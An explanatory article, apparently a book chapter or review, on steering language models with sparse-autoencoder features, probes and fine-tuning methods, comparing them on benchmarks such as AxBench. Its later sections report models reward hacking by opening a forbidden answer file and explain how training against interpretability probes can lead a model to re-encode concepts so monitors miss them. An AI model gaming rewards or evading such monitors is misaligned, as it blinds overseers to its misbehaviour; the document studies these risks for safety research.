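Removing the activation's component along a feature's direction doesn't need an SAE encoder, but it also removes whatever other features contribute along that direction. In the toy example, x has a component of 2.2 along d_3, although feature 3 has a value of only 1. Removing that component gives (1.28, −0.96), which equals 2 d_1 − 1.2 d_3. Feature 3 therefore becomes −1.2 instead of zero, and the logit rises to 1.6 instead of 1.0.

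### Keeping the reconstruction error

Replacing x with an edited reconstruction would lose the reconstruction error, and so change more than the chosen feature. Templeton and colleagues avoided this in Claude 3 Sonnet by editing one feature value in the reconstruction and adding the error back unchanged:

x′ = x̂(edited values) + e

Since e = x − x̂, everything except the edit cancels out, leaving x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i, the clamping formula.

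Suppose the real vector in the toy example were (2.6, 1.0) and the SAE still returned the values 2, 0 and 1. The error would be (0, 0.2) and the original logit 0.3. Passing on only the reconstruction would raise the logit to 0.5 before anyone had changed a feature. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the error accounted for up to 35% of the variance, so leaving it out could disrupt the model far more than the edit itself.

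If researchers keep the error when they ablate a feature by setting it to zero, any part of the concept that lies in the error survives. The concept may also be spread over several features. For example, a single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE corresponds to eleven narrower ones in their largest. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* notes that suppressing the features researchers have found for the Golden Gate Bridge may make the model mention the bridge less, but doesn't show that the model can no longer represent it.

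### Steering, prompting and retraining

The main alternatives to steering change a different part of the system, and most of them last longer.

| Method | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the text that the model receives | as long as the text stays in the conversation |
| Steering | activations at chosen layers and tokens | as long as the operator applies it |
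| Fine-tuning | many weights, through further training on examples | until someone retrains the model or restores the old weights |
| Editing weights | selected weights, by direct calculation | until someone reverses the edit |

Steering changes the model's activations directly, so unlike a prompt, it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so operators can turn it off or apply it to a single user. Its effects can continue after operators turn it off, because text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation and influences what it writes next.

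Whether steering differs from editing weights depends partly on the implementation. Adding the same vector α d_i at every token is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, and saving the new bias would make the change permanent. Clamping is not equivalent to a bias change, because the amount it adds depends on the feature's current value.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering, from May 2024, used the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge and, weakly, to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

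The researchers clamped this feature at ten times the highest value they had seen in the SAE's training data, in the middle layer and for every token of the conversation. The model then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to a steered version called Golden Gate Claude.

The researchers described the feature from texts on which it was active, then steered the model in conversations where the feature was inactive. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the description also fits the feature's later effects, but weaker evidence about its ordinary role, because the model never reaches ten times the maximum on its own. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go outside the normal range to get interesting results. They suspect that a feature is normally active together with related ones, so raising it alone requires a larger change.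 The useful strength varied by feature, typically between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as a single repeating token.

A feature for errors in code had more specific effects. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised it on correct code, the model reported an error that did not exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. With one version of the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on details of the wording.

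Templeton and colleagues also compared features with steering vectors made from one or two positive and negative examples. In two of seven cases the vectors worked about as well as the features, and in the other five only the features steered the model usefully. The comparison favours features, because the researchers chose seven cases where feature steering had already succeeded. They acknowledge vectors made from more examples might do as well or better, and expect features to be most useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to steer.

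### Triggering step-by-step reasoning

Models often solve problems better when prompted to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing one or a few features could have the same effect without the prompt.

To find candidate features, they gave each model 1,000 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason. They ranked SAE features by how much their average value at the start of the answer differed between the two instructions. Then they steered with each candidate separately and kept those that consistently helped on the training questions.

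Their edit acts on a_i, the encoder's output for feature i before the SAE sets negative values to zero. They increased a_i by α times its average size, decoded both the original and the edited values, and added only the difference to x. This is another way of keeping the reconstruction error, and it works even if the feature is inactive, as long as α is large enough to raise a_i above zero.

They made the edit only at the first step of the answer. The table gives the share of GSM8K test questions answered correctly and, in brackets, the average answer length in tokens.

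| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with steering | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

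The large gains over direct prompting show that steering can trigger a useful way of answering, but not that it makes the models more capable. The steered models wrote out some of the working, while the unsteered ones wrote little more than an answer. Steering was less accurate than the chain-of-thought prompt, which doesn't require an SAE, for five of the six models, and for Gemma 3 12B it was 22 points worse. Steering produced shorter answers than the chain-of-thought prompt for all models but one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the answers were four fifths shorter and accuracy was about seven points lower.

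Steering the features also improved accuracy by 5 to 27 points for five of the six models on a logic task that was not used to choose the features. It did not consistently improve accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but chain-of-thought prompting did not help there either. Three models' chain-of-thought answers averaged 495 to 510 tokens, and fewer than 20% were correct, which is worse than guessing among four options. A length limit may have cut off many of these answers, so the GPQA results are weak evidence about whether reasoning would have helped.

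He and colleagues compared their features with the usual steering vector, the average difference between activations under the two prompts. The vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K to 68.4%, close to the 73.3% achieved with a feature. But it raised Gemma 3 4B's only to 16.2% and had almost no effect on Qwen3 4B. He and colleagues attribute the vector's weaker results to formatting and other differences between the prompts that it also contains. The feature may also have done better because they chose it by testing many candidates for their effect on the answers, while they tested only one difference vector per model and adjusted its strength.

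They ran two further checks on what the features represent. In one, they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but without reasoning. This activated the feature less than direct prompting did, so the feature doesn't simply respond to the format. In the other, they suppressed 25 reasoning features in Qwen3 4B while it followed a chain-of-thought prompt. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic task, although the answers stayed long. The features matter for these answers, but showing that the effect is specific to reasoning would again require suppressing equally active, unrelated features as a control.

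### Choosing the output language

A language is easier to recognise than reasoning, so it makes a cleaner test of control. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features that represent one language using only sentences in that language. Many features that are active on, say, Polish text respond to punctuation or spaces and are active on every language. To remove these, the researchers proceeded in three steps:

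1. They collected about 100 sentences in the target language and made a random sequence of tokens to match the length of each.
2. They ran the sentences and the random sequences through the model and its SAE.
3. They kept the features that were active on nearly all the sentences, and discarded those that were also active on nearly all the random sequences.

In Llama 3.1 8B this usually left fewer than five features per language. Directional ablation of a language's top two features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on other languages. The exception was English, where ablation changed little, possibly because the model represents English together with general concepts.

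To steer, Wong and colleagues multiplied each remaining feature's direction by its average value on the sentences, added up the results, scaled the sum to length one and added it to the activations at one layer. They used a prompt that asked for a translation from English without naming the target language. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. They also asked questions about an English passage and scored how well the words of the answer matched the correct answer in the target language, a measure called F1. These are the averages over Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 3 models:

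| Method | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Prompt that names the language | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| LangFIR features | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Difference of average activations, made from parallel texts | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| Best other method that needs only target-language text | 6.8 | 12.6 |

For translation, naming the language in the prompt worked much better than any steering method. For question answering, it did worse than no steering, because the models nearly always continued in English after the long English passage. The prompt named the language before the passage, and naming it again afterwards might have helped. None of the models tested had more than eight billion parameters, and larger models may follow such instructions better.

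The features only slightly outperformed the difference of averages, and they did slightly worse on question answering with Gemma 3 4B. Their practical advantage is that they need no parallel texts, and as few as ten sentences gave comparable results. The filtering was essential, since without the random sequences the translation score for Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of about 19.

### Removing or supplying a concept during fine-tuning

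Steering affects a model only while it is switched on, so a lasting change requires altering what the model learns. Models often learn more from fine-tuning than their trainers intended. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate language, which gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate.

To predict what a model would learn from such a text, Goodfire calculated f_i (g·d_i) for each SAE feature, where g is the gradient of the training loss, and averaged the result over the tokens. The features that training would affect included some for pirate speech, but also one for encouraging language and one for sentences beginning with "So". Removing the pirate directions from the gradient does not solve the problem because, according to Goodfire, the model eventually learns another way to produce the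 behavior that training rewards.

Concept ablation fine-tuning changes the activations instead of the gradient. It ablates the unwanted directions each time the model processes a training example, but not after training. These directions can come from an SAE or another kind of decomposition. With an SAE, researchers read the feature descriptions and choose the unwanted features.

Setting an unwanted feature to zero during training can keep a model from learning to rely on it. Suppose the output is y = a f_1 + c f_3, where feature 1 is the intended cue and feature 3 is the unwanted one. Both weights start at zero, and in every training example both features equal 1 and the target is y = 1. The gradients for a and c are then equal, so training ends with both weights at ½, and a new input with only the unwanted feature produces an output of ½. If researchers set f_3 to zero during training,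 the gradient for c is zero, so training ends with a = 1 and c = 0, and the same new input produces an output of 0.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers proposed a method that seems to do the reverse by adding the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, while fine-tuning on data that would teach it. They make these "persona vectors" by subtracting average activations on answers without the trait from those on answers with it. A persona vector is therefore a steering vector made from contrasting examples, not part of a decomposition.

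Suppose imitating the training data requires a trait level of 1. The model supplies t and the researchers add s with a steering vector, so the loss is (t + s − 1)². Without steering, training raises t from 0 to 1, and the model learns the trait. With s = 1, the loss is already zero, so training leaves t at 0, and the trait is absent once the researchers remove the vector. With s = 0.5, training would raise t to 0.5, and with s = 2, it would lower t to −1.

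Both calculations assume that the network's representation of the concept stays fixed. In a deep network, training can also change how earlier layers represent the concept, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained an image model to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the labels did not determine whether the model should use the bird or the background. After ordinary training, the model was 51.6% accurate on the combination of bird and background it classified worst.

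The researchers estimated the background direction v by subtracting activations for 64 birds shown on land from those for the same birds shown on water. They then added a penalty to the training loss, in its simplest form

λ (g·v)²

Here g is the gradient of the model's classification score, so g·v measures how much the score changes when the activations move along the background direction. This is the slope used to calculate contributions, now used as a training target. The penalty lets the model represent the background as long as the background doesn't affect its answer. Different versions of the penalty in the last layer raised the worst accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

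When the researchers kept penalising the original background direction, however, the model began to represent the background along a new one, so they measured the direction again at regular intervals during training. They also tried erasing the background in a middle layer with a method called LEACE. Linear probes could then hardly detect the background in that layer, but a nonlinear probe still could, with an AUROC above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later, so the information was still available to the rest of the network. In concept ablation too, a concept that linear methods have removed may survive in another form.

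The bird experiment used a difference of averages. For chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues used SAE features to identify the misleading cues automatically, and they report ceiling accuracy even for the worst group. They also reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by penalising how much the training preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction.

### Internal readings as a reward

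Another method leaves the activations alone and changes what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If p is a probe's reading for an unwanted behaviour, the reward can be

task reward − λ p

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* applies this idea to hallucinations, which are expensive to check by other means. Despite its title, the paper takes its readings from trained probes rather than SAE features. Goodfire had Google's Gemini 2.5 check factual claims with web search, then used the results to train probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B. One probe locates factual claims and another predicts whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a correction or a retraction. Two more probes score what it writes, and their scores serve as the reward.

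On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. This figure does not measure how much the model itself improved:

- About 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- About 35 points came from corrections within the text, which kept later claims from building on earlier mistakes.
- About 12.5 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

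The complete system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Even before any reinforcement learning, inserting corrections produced a reduction of 24.9 points through their effect on later text. The strongest argument for the probes is their cost. Training took about 360 steps and $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with a language model and web search as the judge. Goodfire found no decline on standard benchmarks.

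In November 2026 Fel and colleagues used a probe for reward hacking to train models not to cheat. According to Booth, they gave models mathematics puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training taught the models to look at the answers almost every time, but with a penalty based on the probe, they almost never did. When the researchers then gave the models chess problems, the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, and the one trained with it less than 1%. The penalty did not reduce performance without cheating.

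These are large effects, and the chess result suggests that the model learned more than just to avoid one particular file. But the models were about 1/300th the size of the leading systems. Opening a forbidden file also leaves a record that is easy to check, so the trainers could have penalised it without a probe. The method would be most useful for cheating that leaves no such record.

### Whether training teaches a model to evade the probe

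Many safety researchers object to this use of probes. A model can lower its penalty by behaving better, or by continuing to misbehave with activations that the probe no longer recognises, which would ruin the probe as a monitor. A contributor to the online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* calls the approach an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", because optimising a model against an interpretability method eventually makes the method less reliable.

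How easily this happens depends on how the penalty reaches the model. Fel and colleagues separate two effects, which for a single step are

E[p ∇log π] + E[∇p]

Here π is the probability of the text the model writes, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and E is an average over sampled texts. The left-hand term makes texts with a high reading less likely. The right-hand term changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower reading, which is a direct incentive to evade the probe. Trainers can remove the right-hand term by treating the reading as a constant when they compute the gradient.

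That does not remove the risk completely. If the probe reads the model being trained, the model's activations still change with each update, and text that happens to escape detection earns a higher reward. For the hallucination work, Goodfire therefore ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Changing its own activations no longer helps the trained model, because the copy receives only the text. The trained model could still learn to write false claims that the probes classify as true.

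Fel and colleagues describe three things that can happen to a concept when a probe stops detecting it. Training a new probe helps to tell them apart:

| What happened to the concept in that layer | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moved to another direction | fails | works | works |
| It became a nonlinear code | fails | fails | works |
| It disappeared | fails | fails | fails |

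A nonlinear code can be very simple. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. The average is (0, 0) in both cases, so no single direction separates them. Later layers can still compute the product of the two values, which is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

The results so far support part of the objection. When Fel and colleagues let the penalty change the activations directly, the cheating stopped, but the original cheating probe became much less reliable. A new linear probe restored detection. When they treated the reading as a fixed number, the original probe remained largely reliable. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, readings from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness more than continually updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and also preserved detection better.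 The hallucination probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original.

A reliable probe can still make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe that recognised correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly in a model with half a billion parameters. When they added the probe's reading to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. A probe that is accurate on the answers a model writes now may not give useful readings on the answers it learns to write during training.

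Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the technique fail as critics predict, but argues that its experiments show the failure can be avoided. Booth reports Fel's answer that a changed pattern is not necessarily lost, because researchers can recalibrate the probe. This works when they have fresh examples and know which ones contain the behaviour, as they did for a forbidden file. For deception that nobody can verify independently, they would have no reliable labels for a new probe, and could not tell whether the concept had disappeared or every available probe had missed it.

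Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability methods for training and keeping others for testing. Faster tools such as SAEs could guide training, while slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's activations, could test the model before release. The company describes this proposal as hypothetical and concedes that the two sets of tools may not be fully independent, because the most successful methods share assumptions about how models represent concepts.

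## How predictable the change is

Bricken and colleagues expected a good decomposition to let people change a network's behaviour predictably. Steering can certainly have large effects, but many of the published examples involve features that researchers selected because steering with them worked. An operator who wants to steer a model in use has to know beforehand what will happen. That expectation contains four claims, which researchers can test separately:

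1. Changing the feature has the effect that its description suggests.
2. The effect depends on the strength in a known way, so the operator can choose a strength in advance.
3. Side effects are small, or the operator can foresee them.
4. The text stays fluent and still does what the user asked.

A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. Golden Gate Claude clearly showed the intended effect, but it claimed to be a bridge instead of doing what most users asked.

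### Steering on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure these effects. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. They steered with each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and ran every test on every feature so that they would also notice unexpected effects.

The researchers measured general ability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (many school and university subjects) and PubMedQA (medical research). Accuracy changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The same range held for all 29 features tested, which surprised the researchers. If it also held for the millions of untested features, choosing a strength would be much easier.

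Within this range, some features did what their labels suggested and others did not. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. But raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest that the model would become more careful. The label correctly describes the feature as active on discussions of gender bias, but this doesn't indicate whether raising the feature increases or decreases bias.

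The same feature raised the age bias score by 13%, more than it raised the score for the bias it is named after. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Most encouragingly, a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy.

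All these tests were multiple-choice, so they could not show whether the model still wrote well. The researchers also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered. In a small comparison, prompting had side effects similar to those of steering with features, so some side effects may come from the model rather than the steering method, for instance because opinions on abortion and immigration often occur together in its training text.

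*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off, in which steering improved a model's safety behaviour but worsened its unrelated abilities. Steering can also weaken the effects of a model's safety training.

### AxBench

Anthropic did not compare features with other steering methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made that comparison on 500 concepts. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, gave a model ordinary instructions, and used each method to work the concept into the answers. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points:

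- concept (c): how well the answer includes the concept
- instruction (i): how well the answer relates to the instruction
- fluency (f): how fluent the answer is

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Suppose an answer is fluent and follows the instruction but ignores the concept, so its ratings are 2, 2 and 0. The benchmark scores it 0, because S approaches 0 as the lowest rating approaches zero and its reciprocal grows without limit. An ordinary average would be 1.33, so a method that did nothing would score well. S is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and 1 for three ratings of 1.

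Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters, at two layers in each. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on every concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. The benchmark therefore measures how well steering works after the strength is tuned, not whether anyone could have predicted the right strength. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

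| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
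| Difference of average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were far behind. But SAE features may have succeeded occasionally, since their average of 0.165 could come from 11% of the answers scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0.

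The right-hand column shows that a method can be good at detecting a concept but bad at producing it. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method, but was one of the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering became slightly worse.

The effect of steering strength also depended on the layer. Stronger steering always made answers follow the instruction less well. In later layers it also increased the concept rating, but in earlier layers the rating rose and then fell. An operator who increased the strength in an earlier layer to get more of a concept could therefore get less of it.

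The low score for SAE features partly reflects the quality of their labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label may steer well towards a different concept and still score zero. Two replies to AxBench start from this problem.

### Features that respond and features that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular things. The paper first lists the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, then uses them to give the feature a score for each role.

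The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and steer with the feature at a high strength. They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the possible next tokens and calculate

(1 − r/|V|) p

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so for a token near the top of the ranking the score is almost equal to p. The full score subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, which is usually close to zero. The test takes one run of the model per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

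Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of the same two sizes of Gemma 2. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores but output scores near zero, and those in the last third mostly showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

One early feature, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Later layers evidently use this feature as information about what the text contains when predicting what comes next. Its description is therefore accurate about what the feature responds to, but steering with the feature does not make the model write "primary". A late feature for hair, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made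 the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Removing features with low output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the promoted tokens. This test favours the output score, because both measures use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a more independent check, and Arad and colleagues repeated it on the larger model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
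| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original scores. Relative to Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run, the scores were 86% higher in layer 20 and 21% higher in layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from the originals because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. If repeating an experiment can change a score from 0.140 to 0.387, a small difference between two studies does not show which method is better.

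The filter also excludes every concept whose feature has a low output score, while the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts. An operator who wants to steer towards an excluded concept learns only that its feature probably won't work. This is still useful, because finding it out takes little compute and happens before the operator generates any steered text.

There is no settled way to choose which features to use for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. It suggests also using the related features that an SAE splits a concept into.

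### Labels from tagged posts

The other approach is to keep the features and replace their labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They calculated the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They then matched features to the tags those features predicted best. They required each tag to occur at least 50 times, discarded features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

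They used AxBench's ratings to test the matches in two layers of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On several forums, feature steering came close to AxBench's LoRA scores of about 0.6, but prompting still did better overall.

Prompts also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, so part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. The concept rating alone is stronger evidence for the relabelling. Steering was well behind prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia's labels, but the new labels closed most of the gap. Steered answers then contained the right concept nearly as often as prompted ones, and they were still worse mainly in fluency and in following the instruction.

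Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature from 20 values between 100 and 575. They say AxBench differed by using a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper describes selecting a separate strength for each concept. The choice of strength is therefore unlikely to explain the better scores. Neither study shows how to predict a suitable strength without trying several.

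The published examples show how the ratings work in practice:

| Feature label | Instruction | Steered answer | Fluency, concept, instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Say "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| China | Suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 1, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Ornithology | Tell the history of Walt Disney | A biography of Disney as a bird | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
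| Spain | Write an example of a code block | Code with a comment in Spanish | 2, 0, 0 | 0 |

The guide to Beijing deserves its zero because the user asked about Alabama. The biography's zero is harder to defend, because the text is about a bird and the judge found no ornithology in it. Jørgensen and Hansen collected other cases in which the judge missed a related topic, so AxBench may underrate steering that works in an unexpected way. In a small trial, students gave some answers higher scores than the language model did, but there was no clear bias for or against any method.

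Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Labels based on where a feature is active therefore predicted its effects fairly well here, a more encouraging result than Arad and colleagues'. Human tags may describe topics better than automatic labels do. The result may not extend far beyond this model, because the same procedure failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

### Whether prompting is a fair comparison

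Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions but not to respond to altered activations. They describe feature steering as controlled damage and don't expect it to replace prompts in products.

This objection matters little to an operator choosing a method. The model can already follow instructions, so prompting requires nothing extra from the operator, and it works better on these tasks. But prompting is the wrong comparison for a researcher testing whether a feature causes what its label describes, because a model may perfectly follow an instruction to mention baseball whether or not a particular feature represents baseball. The useful controls are other features and random directions of the same strength.

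AxBench also tests the kind of control that prompts should be best at. Every concept has a short description in words, and nothing about the task should stop the model from including the concept when prompted. But when Anthropic suppressed features for fake and fictional content, an instruction to ignore the possibility of a test would have raised that possibility. Users can also override some prompts with jailbreaks. Steering could be worth its drawbacks in such cases, but AxBench's ranking is not evidence for or against this.

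### Vectors learned from labelled examples

Where operators do have labelled examples, ReFT-r1 shows that a single vector can steer much better than an SAE feature. A recursive feature machine is another way to learn such a vector, and a paper published in *Science* in 2026 used it for language models. The method first fits a predictor g(x), which estimates from the activation vector whether a concept is present. It then calculates

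M = average of ∇g(x) ∇g(x)ᵀ

∇g(x) is the gradient of the predictor, so the matrix M shows which directions in activation space affect the prediction most. The method gives those directions more weight, fits the predictor again, and repeats both steps. The concept vector is the leading eigenvector of M, which is the direction with the largest effect.

Such a vector could share the probe's weakness in steering. In the toy example, the better probe for feature 3 had the weights (0, 1.25), which point along feature 2. A predictor with those weights has the same gradient on every input, so the leading eigenvector of M is (0, 1), and steering with it would switch on feature 2 instead of feature 3. A real network may not have this problem, but good detection doesn't rule it out. AxBench did not include recursive feature machines, so its ranking doesn't show whether they steer better than ReFT-r1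 or a prompt.

### How the effect changes with strength

Even in a simple model, twice the strength does not mean twice the effect. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, the intended one starts 4 logits behind, and each unit of steering raises it by 0.5. Its probability at strength α is

1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.5α))

This gives 2% at strength 0, 12% at 4, 50% at 8 and 88% at 12. The curve always rises, though not in a straight line, and an operator who has measured it at two points can calculate the rest. Later layers can break this pattern because they may respond differently to large changes than to small ones.

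Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for such breaks in three small chat models. They varied the steering strength and compared steering with one feature, several features at once and random directions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, one feature was active when the model gave the disclaimer that, as an AI, it had no feelings. Another was active on text about humans creating art. The table gives the share of answers that contained a disclaimer under steering with the disclaimer feature, and the share that contained philosophical vocabulary under steering with the art feature.

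| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer feature: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Art feature: answers with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art feature behaves roughly as hoped, but raising the disclaimer feature removes disclaimers as thoroughly as lowering it does. At a strength of 500, the model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation. Most of these answers were also damaged. Only 12 of 96 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

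A similar feature in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gives a cleaner example. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, and the share of answers written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was nearly as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the situation in which the feature is active, and not everything the feature causes. Another possible interpretation is that the label was right, because suppressing the feature did reduce disclaimers, and that the switch to "we" is a side effect. Either way, nobody could have predicted that switch from the texts that activate the feature.

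How often this happens is unknown. A search through the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen3 found no other convincing case. But Qwen3 already repeats itself at the strengths that change its style, so the search was very unlikely to find one.

Side effects also do not simply add up. Suppressing any one of three Qwen3 features at a strength of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers kept the form of a recipe but had invented codes in place of ingredients and quantities. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount had this effect in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other sets of three features never had it, although they harmed the text in other ways. Total strength explains some of the damage from joint steering, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, where suppressing one feature at a matching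 strength did about as much harm as suppressing three.

The same experiments cast doubt on some earlier reports that steered text stays fluent. Researchers commonly check fluency by looking for very short answers, repeated words and repeated characters. In some conditions, this check missed that the model was repeating whole phrases with slight changes, even though the variety of its vocabulary had fallen to about a third of normal.

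### Forecasting side effects

If operators cannot avoid side effects, they might still predict which features have few. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this from statistics available before steering. The study covers 300 features in each of four models and defines a clean feature by two measures.

Stability is the degree to which a feature has the same effect in every context. If Δ_n is the change in all the logits in context n, and Δ̄ is the average of these changes, stability is the average of

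|cos(Δ_n, Δ̄)|

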